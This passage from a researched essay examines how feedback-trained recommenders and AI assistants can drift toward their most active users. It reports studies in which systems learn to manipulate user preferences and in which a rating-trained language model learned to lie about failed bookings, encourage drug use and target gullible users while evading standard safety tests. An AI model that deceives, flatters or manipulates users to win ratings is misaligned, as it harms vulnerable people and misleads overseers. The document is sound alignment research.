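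Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more might do better. They also studied the algorithm at only one point in time, so their results can't show whether its choices would become more extreme with retraining.

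Evidence from YouTube suggests the opposite. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots that copied real people's viewing histories. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The researchers deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos among the 125 people.

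On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was greatest for the most partisan viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the history contained 30 videos or 120. Homepage suggestions changed more slowly, especially when the history was long.

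The experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is good evidence against the popular belief that YouTube leads people step by step towards extremism, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But they treat the difference between a person's viewing and the bots' as a measure of the person's own preferences. Those preferences may partly reflect years of earlier recommendations, which the experiment can't undo.

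Other experiments measured people's attitudes directly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, gave people more partisan recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and detected no polarising effect. The researchers included Chaney and Stewart, who had warned about feedback loops after simulating them. Researchers also found no effect on polarisation in several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, which tested a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources.

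Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer one explanation for such null results. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch and others kept the feed they already used. The effects of switching depended on its direction:

| Change in the share of people who … | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
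|---|---|---|
| used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| followed any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after switching it off. Consistent with this, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who never switched.

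This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing entrenchment, because an early influence seems to persist through the choices people made under it. But no participant went through both changes. The people whose algorithm was switched on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, which isn't the default, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

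In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the longest of these experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative rankings meant to improve people's feeds. One promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and another added reliable news.

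Together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. It has risen by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Participants spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

The effect on polarisation was small and only just significant, and Stray and colleagues had tested ten main outcomes, which increases the risk of a chance finding. On the other hand, all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a similar reduction of 2.1 degrees. The extra time on X is interesting for a different reason. Simulations often assume that a recommender is very good at getting clicks, but here researchers outside the company changed the ranking for other purposes and people stayed longer. (They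 could change only desktop feeds, so some of that time may have come from phones.)

These results are mixed. Models such as the one in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) still predict harmful loops. But Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion about whether recommenders create echo chambers. Their paper cites the YouTube bot study as evidence both for and against echo chambers.

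### What carries over to an assistant

Most of the field experiments measured political attitudes, which are a poor guide to whether an assistant still writes good replies for programmers. They also changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with hundreds of millions of users, too few for their reactions to have much effect on a model trained on everyone's. Such experiments can measure how a ranking affects people, but not what happens when their changed behaviour trains the next ranking. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't estimate the further effects of changing a whole platform. Testing the full loop would take something like the comparison of two copies described at the beginning.

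Personalisation makes an even bigger difference. Chaney and colleagues write the score that many recommenders give an item as

score = θ_u · β_i

where θ_u is a list of numbers describing user u's tastes, β_i is a matching list describing item i, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Everybody shares the item descriptions, but each user has a separate θ. If fans of action films click a million times, the system learns more about action films, while the entry for somebody who watches documentaries can stay the same. That person's recommendations needn't change much.

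An assistant can adapt to the conversation, but its weights are usually the same for everyone. Qiu and colleagues observe that language models mostly learn from all users collectively. An assistant's default style is like a popularity chart in that everyone gets the same one. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, popularity charts caused the most homogenisation across the whole community.

The reassuring results from YouTube therefore apply only partly to AI assistants. A viewer can clear far-right videos from the sidebar in about 30 views by watching other things, because the sidebar responds to that viewer's own history. A programmer who dislikes a chatty assistant can correct it in her own conversations, but those corrections won't undo the effect of other people's feedback on the shared weights.

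Active users also have a different kind of advantage with assistants than with recommenders. A recommender may serve an occasional shopper badly because it has little data about her, whereas an assistant can serve an occasional user badly because it has been trained on someone else's preferences. Collecting more data about the occasional user would help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if the data were used to change the shared model or give her a personal version.

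Exposure bias carries over to assistants more directly, and Jiang and colleagues' remedy, a growing catalogue, is hard to apply to them. An assistant writes new text every time, so in one sense its catalogue grows without limit. But if all the new replies have the same warm tone, users still can't react to a blunt one.

A viewer can't click on a video that isn't on the page, but a user can ask an assistant for something it never offers by default, for example by typing "just give me the code". Milli and colleagues point out that social media platforms rarely observe what people say they want, whereas assistants constantly receive explicit requests. A company that trains on these requests can learn about preferences that its current model never satisfies.

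This only works when people know what they are missing. In the earlier example of the college adviser, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask why the chatbot no longer mentions it.

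## Can an assistant change what its users reward?

In most of the examples so far, programmers changed an assistant's feedback by leaving or no longer reacting. They could also stay and come to like the chatty replies. Approval would rise in either case, but this time no programmers would be missing from the data or complaining. Whether the change is a success depends on how it came about, which the ratings don't record.

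### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues, who came up with the examples of Alice's fast food and Bob's conspiracy theories, replace this with a dynamic-reward MDP. It has five parts:

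- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person would give this step when in cognitive state θ

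Under T, the system can change the person as well as the world. Two versions of the same person can also disagree about the same event under R_θ, as when someone regrets a decision they once defended. An instruction to maximise reward is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version of the person judges the outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the greatest ambition of becoming a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but if he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

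Here is a simplified version with three months and made-up rewards. In any month when the assistant encourages Derek, he writes poetry and is unhappy. In any other month he does something else, and his ambition returns. The ambitious Derek values a month of poetry at +10, the unhappy Derek values it at −10, and both value other months at 0. The assistant's plans then score as follows:

| Plan | Judged by the initial Derek | Each month judged by the Derek living it | Judged by the final Derek |
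|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him every month | +30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for two months, then stop | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The initial Derek would want encouragement throughout, and the current Derek would want none. The final Derek makes the oddest recommendation, that the assistant make him a poet for two months and then stop, so that when he judges the outcome he is ambitious again and glad to have written poetry. Carroll and colleagues find the same three policies in their full version.

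### When changing the user pays

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time judge each step by the current self, since the person clicking is whoever the user has become by then. Bob's case shows why this can reward influence. Before his conversion, Bob gives 10 to each step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. After his conversion, he gives −100 for being left alone and +100 for conspiracy theories. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H, while showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

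−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total reward of 20, while converting him gives 0. Over three steps, converting him gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. The system doesn't need to be given the goal of converting Bob, because his tastes are part of the environment and changing them is one way to get a higher total.

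Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the change. This is because any reward it gives up to cause the change is lost only once, while the gain continues.

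Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will keep recommending it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring planning over longer periods.

Language models usually learn from ratings people give after reading a reply. Carroll and colleagues compare this to judging by the final self. By that standard, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates his conversion 100 and the unconverted Bob rates being left alone only 10. Collecting new feedback doesn't necessarily help, since a converted Bob will ask for more of the same.

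### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for what the system should maximise. The table gives the recommendation under each standard when Bob starts out unconverted and the system interacts with him for at least three steps.

| Whose judgement counts | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Encourage Derek? |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | No | Yes |
| The current self at each step | Yes | No |
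| The final self | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| The current self, looking only one step ahead | No | Yes |
| The self who would have developed without the system | No | Yes |
| One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| The current self, with no influence allowed | No | No |
| Every possible self, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | No | No |

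Looking one step ahead doesn't work in Derek's case because he is still ambitious when the encouragement begins. Asking who he would have been without the system doesn't work either, because he would have stayed ambitious.

Only the last two standards avoid questionable influence in both cases, and they do so by recommending that the system do nothing. But the last standard rules out any plan that even one possible version of the user objects to, however much the others would gain. A therapy chatbot or a tutor exists to change people, so it might be able to do very little under such a rule.

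### When a user comes to value correction

Another of the examples makes doing nothing look much less attractive. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Her rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, with a nudge in place of a conspiracy theory. No formula that sees only these numbers can approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories, although many people would want to. (Others would say that the trainer should leave Diana alone, because she asked it to.)

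An assistant can change what its users reward, for better or worse. One programmer might at first dislike an assistant that points out mistakes in her plans, but come to value it because her code fails less often. Another might come to enjoy praise because his assistant has persuaded him that his code is better than it is. Both would give their assistants higher ratings. A company that refused to let its assistant influence anybody would lose the first programmer's improvement, while one that simply followed the ratings would encourage the second programmer's mistake.

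Information from outside the ratings can separate the two. *Who's in Charge?* calls an interaction disempowering if it leaves a person's beliefs less accurate, or their judgements and actions less true to their own values. A change in behaviour doesn't count by itself. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but hasn't been disempowered, and deferring to advice can also be reasonable. By this definition, the first programmer has gained because she understands her code better, while the second has lost.

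The definition is harder to apply to tone. A programmer who has come to enjoy small talk with her assistant isn't wrong about anything, so it may help to look at how her taste changed as well as the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes this approach in experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and separately whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. Someone persuaded by good evidence would affect only the second measure.

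### Estimating a recommender's influence in advance

Ideally, a company would know how a new system will change people's preferences before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate this from records of what earlier systems showed people and what they chose. A model trained on these records predicts how a person's preferences will develop. The company can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under an untried recommender.

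Carroll and colleagues judge which preference changes are worrying by comparing them with changes that seem fairly safe. One comparison assumes that preferences stay as they were at the start. The other uses "natural" shifts, the changes that would happen if a recommender chose items at random. Their penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the items people choose, one based on the preferences people have developed, one on their initial preferences and one on their natural preferences.

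They tested this on simulated users. The results for recommenders that planned ahead were:

| Value of the chosen items according to | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences users developed | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total (from unrounded scores) | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, what they ended up choosing was worth nothing. The penalised recommender got 30% less engagement but did far better on the other two scores, partly because it was trained to do well on them. Its higher total therefore doesn't prove that users were better off.

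In those tests the recommenders could learn directly from the simulated users. A company would have to rely on its predictive model, and a penalised recommender trained only against that model did nearly as well, with a total of 15.52. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders, estimating a total of 7.17 for the ordinary recommender trained in the same way when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a company could have used it to choose between the two.

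The researchers had designed the simulation so that influencing people would be rewarded, and they had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices. Real people's preferences also depend on what they believe about the world, which is harder to predict. The method would be harder still to apply to an assistant, because people can use a feed of random posts but not an assistant that gives random replies. The penalty also discourages all departures from the two baselines, including when a programmer comes to appreciate being corrected.

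### Singling out the users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would teach a language model to manipulate people. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users.

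Some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some asked for help with a booking that would fail because of a technical error. Some were considering something risky, and others asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, telling people that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out risks, and agreeing with extreme political views.

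In these first tests every user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers so divided the therapy users into a gullible group that rewarded harmful encouragement and an independent group that didn't. Even when the gullible group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

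A model can please both a group of 2% and the other 98% by treating them differently, so the smaller group doesn't need a majority to change how the assistant treats it. This ability to adapt to context can keep a majority's tastes from spoiling a minority's replies, but it also allows an assistant to harm a few people while average satisfaction goes up and the other 98% see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired with bookings. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out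 of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of the therapy users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Those tests didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harm, so it is uncertain how much of this would happen with real ones. They argue that the exact share of real users who reward harm hardly matters if a very small share is enough to produce the behaviour. This is reasonable as long as some real users do reward harm and the model can identify them. The experiment also made user ratings almost the only training goal. OpenAI combined ratings with other signals when training ChatGPT, but its April 2025 update still made the model flatter users, which showed that the other signals can fail to counteract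 ratings. The models in the experiment were also small by today's standards. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, but a current model might be better both at resisting such training and at exploiting it.

### Evidence since 2024

Some later research, such as *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), has continued to study models that compete for simulated audiences. Repeating the experiment by Williams and colleagues on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically, so the evidence from real users comes from observing them.

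*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, though about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Users had often invited such replies by asking for validation or a verdict. The study also tested a reward model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which didn't reliably discourage disempowering replies and sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two.

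In around 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted a false belief with Claude's support and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them still held the belief at the end of the conversation, which may be why these conversations got more thumbs-up than average. This doesn't show that training on ratings caused the harmful replies.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether careful reasoning would protect people from sycophantic chatbots. They simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever evidence, true or false, best supports the opinion the user just stated.

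In the simulation, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, so a user who starts out undecided becomes 99% certain once one side has just 12 more pieces of evidence than the other. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became that certain of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but was significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50–70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic.

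Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that it might be sycophantic also helped only partly. Unlike the simulated users, real users have other sources of information, but they also reason less well.

### When an assistant learns from people who trust it

The chatbot in that simulation never learns from its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, adds that half of the loop. In its model, one assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, each from their own noisy measurements. The users tell the assistant their beliefs, the assistant combines them, and the users then take its answer into account.

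Let λ1 be how much the assistant trusts each user and λ2 how much each user trusts the assistant, where 1 means trusting somebody's stated confidence completely. Confidence, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate, then changes as follows:

assistant's next confidence = own evidence + λ1 × (sum of all users' confidence)

each user's next confidence = own evidence + λ2 × (assistant's confidence)

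The mistake is that everyone treats what they hear as new evidence. A user mentions a hunch, the assistant absorbs it, and when the assistant repeats it the user takes this as independent support. The user reports the hunch again with more confidence, and the assistant counts it again. Substituting one equation into the other shows that each trip around the loop multiplies the assistant's old confidence by

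(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If this value is below 1, the echoes fade and everybody's beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so chance errors in the earliest measurements eventually outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues proved that above 1 the group has no chance of settling on the truth. In their simulations, every run at 1.1 settled on a false answer, and the runs at 0.9 approached the right one.

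With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for false convergence. With hundreds of millions of users, far less trust would be enough, but trust in each person usually falls as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant averages its users' views instead of adding them up, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the threshold becomes λ2 > 1. False convergence then requires users to give the assistant's stated confidence more than full weight, regardless of the number of users.

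The model gives every user the same influence. If users differ, the product becomes a sum of λ1 × λ2 over all of them, so the users who add most to the loop are those who both supply much of the assistant's feedback and trust its replies. The false consensus would also lean towards the early errors of the users whose views the assistant weighted most. An active group could therefore spread its mistakes to everyone else, and later feedback would appear to confirm them.

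Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and also an authority that summarised their views for them. Opinions converged close to one end of a scale from 0 to 1 on all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations. On one topic, opinions began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. However, the same model played everybody, its instructions specified how far to trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence. The convergence may partly reflect the model's own opinions or its readiness to agree.

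### Did people's messages become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They analysed about 740,000 conversations spanning a year, after removing many that appeared to come from automated programs. Their main measure was the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged these concepts in a tree from general to specific and counted a set of messages as diverse if its concepts mostly came from distant branches.

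If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of concepts about values fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, possibly because they were discovering more uses for the chatbot. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups.

The researchers also looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, wouldn't alter the trend suddenly on those dates. However, a new version can also differ in what it does well or refuses to do, and people may immediately change what they ask for. Their requests could then become less varied without anyone's beliefs changing. On another measure, the trend after one of the switches was upwards, though not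 quite statistically significant.

The users were changing too, so Qiu and colleagues followed individuals and controlled for factors such as language and how long each person had been using the site. All six versions of this analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. The analysis also covered only the most active 1% of users, so it can't show whether occasional users' ideas narrowed as well, or whether they moved towards those of the heavy users.

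WildChat also does not establish that the new versions had learned from these people. Its data comes from a separate site that gave access to OpenAI's models, and the researchers assume that the site's users resemble ChatGPT users generally. They call the evidence preliminary and suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised experiments.

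## What can keep an updating assistant from serving only its most active users?

A company can change how much each reaction counts, whose reactions it collects, what else its training rewards, how often it updates, or how many people share one default. Each remedy helps with some causes of drift but does little about others, and most mean giving up some data, speed or average satisfaction.

### Counting people instead of reactions

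The most direct remedy is reweighting. If each member of group g sends m_g messages and reacts to a fraction f_g of the replies, the company gives each of that group's reactions a weight of

1 / (m_g × f_g)

Every group then counts in proportion to its number of users. In the earlier example, the most active 10% of users each gave 20 times as much feedback as the others. Out of 1,000 users, the 100 active ones might leave 2,000 reactions and the other 900 one each. If each reaction from an active user has a weight of 0.05 and every other reaction has a weight of 1, the active group's share of the total weight falls from 69% to 10%. The share of feedback favouring warm replies falls from 64% to 35%, the true share among users.

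The corrected figure is noisier because most of the reactions now count for very little. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 905 ≈ 1,105

After reweighting, the 2,900 reactions carry about as much information as 1,105 equally weighted ones. Reweighting is still worthwhile here because it removes a bias of about 29 percentage points and, if reactions are independent, raises the standard error only from 0.9 to 1.4 points. The real loss of precision is probably smaller, since 20 reactions from one person carry less information than one reaction each from 20 people.

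YouTube limited its heaviest viewers' influence in a similar way in the system that Covington and Adams (2016) describe in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), using a fixed number of training examples per user improved live performance and stopped a small, very active group from dominating the loss. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) suggests why this need not hurt heavy users much. Extra weight helps an inactive user more with each update, and the model still has plenty of data from active users.

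Giving every user equal weight is one reasonable choice, but a company that thinks heavy users should have some extra influence could instead correct only for the feedback rate, so that each message counts equally. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) uses a setting, α, to adjust how many training samples each user supplies, from the same number for everyone at α = 0 to a number that matches the user's activity at α = 1. The paper also gives a reason not to reduce every heavy user's weight. The three standard datasets it examined include a significant number of heavy users with unusual tastes, whose data helps a system recommend less popular items.

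A company that doesn't want to profile its users can reweight feedback more easily by topic than by person. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* groups conversations by meaning, estimates the satisfaction rate in each group, and averages these rates, weighting each by its group's share of all conversations. In tests on public data with simulated feedback, the plain average of the feedback was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true satisfaction rate, and the best corrected estimate was 4 to 13 points away.

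That correction worked only when the researchers supplied rough prior knowledge of how often people press thumbs-up and how much more often they press thumbs-down. Without that knowledge, the corrected estimates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. This would happen if 25% of users were satisfied and 4% of each group, satisfied and dissatisfied, reacted. It would also happen if 80% were satisfied but only 1.25% of them reacted, compared with 15% of the dissatisfied. Collecting more of the same data would not show which is true.

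Silence causes a related problem. Meta's heart model treated every reply without a heart as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* instead estimates two quantities for each reply, the probability p that the user liked it and the probability t that the user would act on liking it, for example by copying the text. If nothing happens, the probability that the user liked the reply is

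p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose a reply has an 80% chance of pleasing the user before we know whether it was copied. If people copy 90% of the good answers to factual questions, an uncopied answer has only a 29% chance of having pleased the user. In casual chat, where people might copy 5% of the replies they like, an uncopied reply still has a 79% chance. The method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but those estimates are hard to check when nobody has recorded what the silent users thought. The method's tests, too, used simulated feedback.

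Reweighting mainly corrects reporting shift. It can't recover the views of a group that never reacts, because there are no reactions to weight, and it will mislead if the few programmers who do react are unlike the rest. It also doesn't bring back people who have left. A company could partly compensate for their absence by weighting groups by their share of sign-ups instead of current users. In the earlier model with users who want −1 and +1, equal numbers of each kind join every round, so weighting by sign-ups would keep the system at 0. At c = 1, a gap between the groups would shrink by 63% each round instead of growing by 10%. But some members of each group would have to stay long enough to leave feedback.

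### Training for the worst-served users

Reweighting requires the company to know which groups exist. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose model of departing users showed how a small imbalance can grow, proposed using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which doesn't require this knowledge. DRO trains a system for the least favourable reweighting of its data, within a limit.

Let P be the data as collected and Q a reweighted version of it. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

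D(Q‖P) = average under P of (Q(z)/P(z) − 1)²

where z is an example in the data. All the versions with a divergence of at most r form a "ball" around P. DRO minimises the highest average loss that any of them produces:

worst-case loss = max over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r of the average loss under Q

If the smallest group's share of the data is α, setting r to (1/α − 1)² guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the worst-case loss. If that share is 10%, r is 81. The company needs a guess at the size of the smallest group it wants to protect, but not a list of its members.

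Searching through every possible reweighting would be impractical. Fortunately, the same quantity has an equivalent form, called its dual:

worst-case loss = min over η of [C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η]

η is a threshold, and C is a constant that is larger when the protected group is smaller. Examples with a loss below η have no effect on training, and the rest count by the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds η. If η is 1, losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 contribute 0, 0.25 and 4. Training therefore stops improving replies for people who are already well served and focuses on those who get the worst replies. In practice, engineers can treat η as a setting and try several values.

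In the classifier simulation described earlier, ordinary training eventually failed the smaller group, but DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the smaller group was only 1% of the data, the classifier was right about 75% of the time for that group.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people. They trained ten simple autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, using five mixtures of the two dialects and either ordinary training or DRO. Crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one of the systems, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used responses from 1,000 workers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink over time.

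Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with only a slight decrease for the majority. Workers' comments suggest they particularly valued help with slang, which ordinary training had neglected. These results are encouraging, but the workers retyped assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect, and the retention figures don't reflect people actually staying or leaving.

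DRO can raise the average loss much more when groups want opposite things. Suppose 90% of users want −1, 10% want +1, and each user's loss is the distance from what they want. Ordinary training chooses −1, for an average loss of 0.2. DRO chooses a value close to 0, which cuts the minority's loss from 2 to about 1 but raises the average loss to about 1. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their approach to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and they acknowledge the familiar objection that the principle is extremely risk-averse.

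Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an adversary can create a group with high losses that looks just like a neglected minority. They left open whether a method can both protect unknown minorities and resist attackers. The defence against trolls that Ju and colleagues tested removes people who disagree with everyone else, while DRO gives such people more weight. Careless users are a problem too, because a reward model can't predict random clicks. Their losses stay high, so DRO would keep giving them extra weight.

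DRO is best suited to induced change because it can improve the assistant for a struggling group before its members leave. After they leave, they are missing from P and from every reweighting of it.

### Asking people who wouldn't have volunteered

A company can survey a random sample of users instead of relying on those who press feedback buttons. If it surveyed 1,000 of the users in the earlier example and all of them answered, it would find that 35% preferred warmth, give or take 3 points. That would be far more useful than an estimate of 64% from millions of reactions.

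Many people won't answer. If 40% of the active users and 10% of the others reply, the result is 45%. But the company knows whom it asked, so it can calculate each group's response rate and correct for the difference. It can also write to people who have stopped using the assistant, whom a feedback button can't reach. However, the requests interrupt people, and asking too often would annoy them.

A company can recruit a panel of people to evaluate possible responses. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered 5 to 20 prompts on matters of judgement and ranked four possible responses to each. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience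 and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the document. Participants had to read English, and they judged each response without considering wider effects, so somebody might approve of an erotic story without thinking about children's safety. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

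Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same panel to find out why people preferred certain responses. Participants rated criteria such as "present both sides" from −10 to 10, and could write their own. These ratings record how much something matters to a person, which comparisons leave out. In the earlier case of the Pell Grant, they could have shown that a few students badly needed to hear about the grant, even though most would have voted to leave it out. (People who know how the ratings work could exaggerate, though.)

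To check the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. In each pair of responses, the one that scored higher on the criteria matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time and the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Criteria that describe a group's preferences fairly well can therefore still be a poor guide to what an individual member wants.

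The project released a full version of the criteria, which keeps conflicting views, and a short version, which keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the panel. Using a panel changes whose views are considered, but someone still has to decide what to do when its members disagree.

How the company asks for preferences also matters. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare language models' responses, warns that voters may favour responses that are long, confident or conversational, or that have more emojis, even if the information is no better. Some may not read both responses before they vote. Even a panel with the right mix of people could therefore push an assistant towards a pleasant but less useful style.

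An earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), gathered principles from the public on Polis, an online platform for deliberation, and combined them into a written "constitution". It went further by fine-tuning a language model to follow that constitution.

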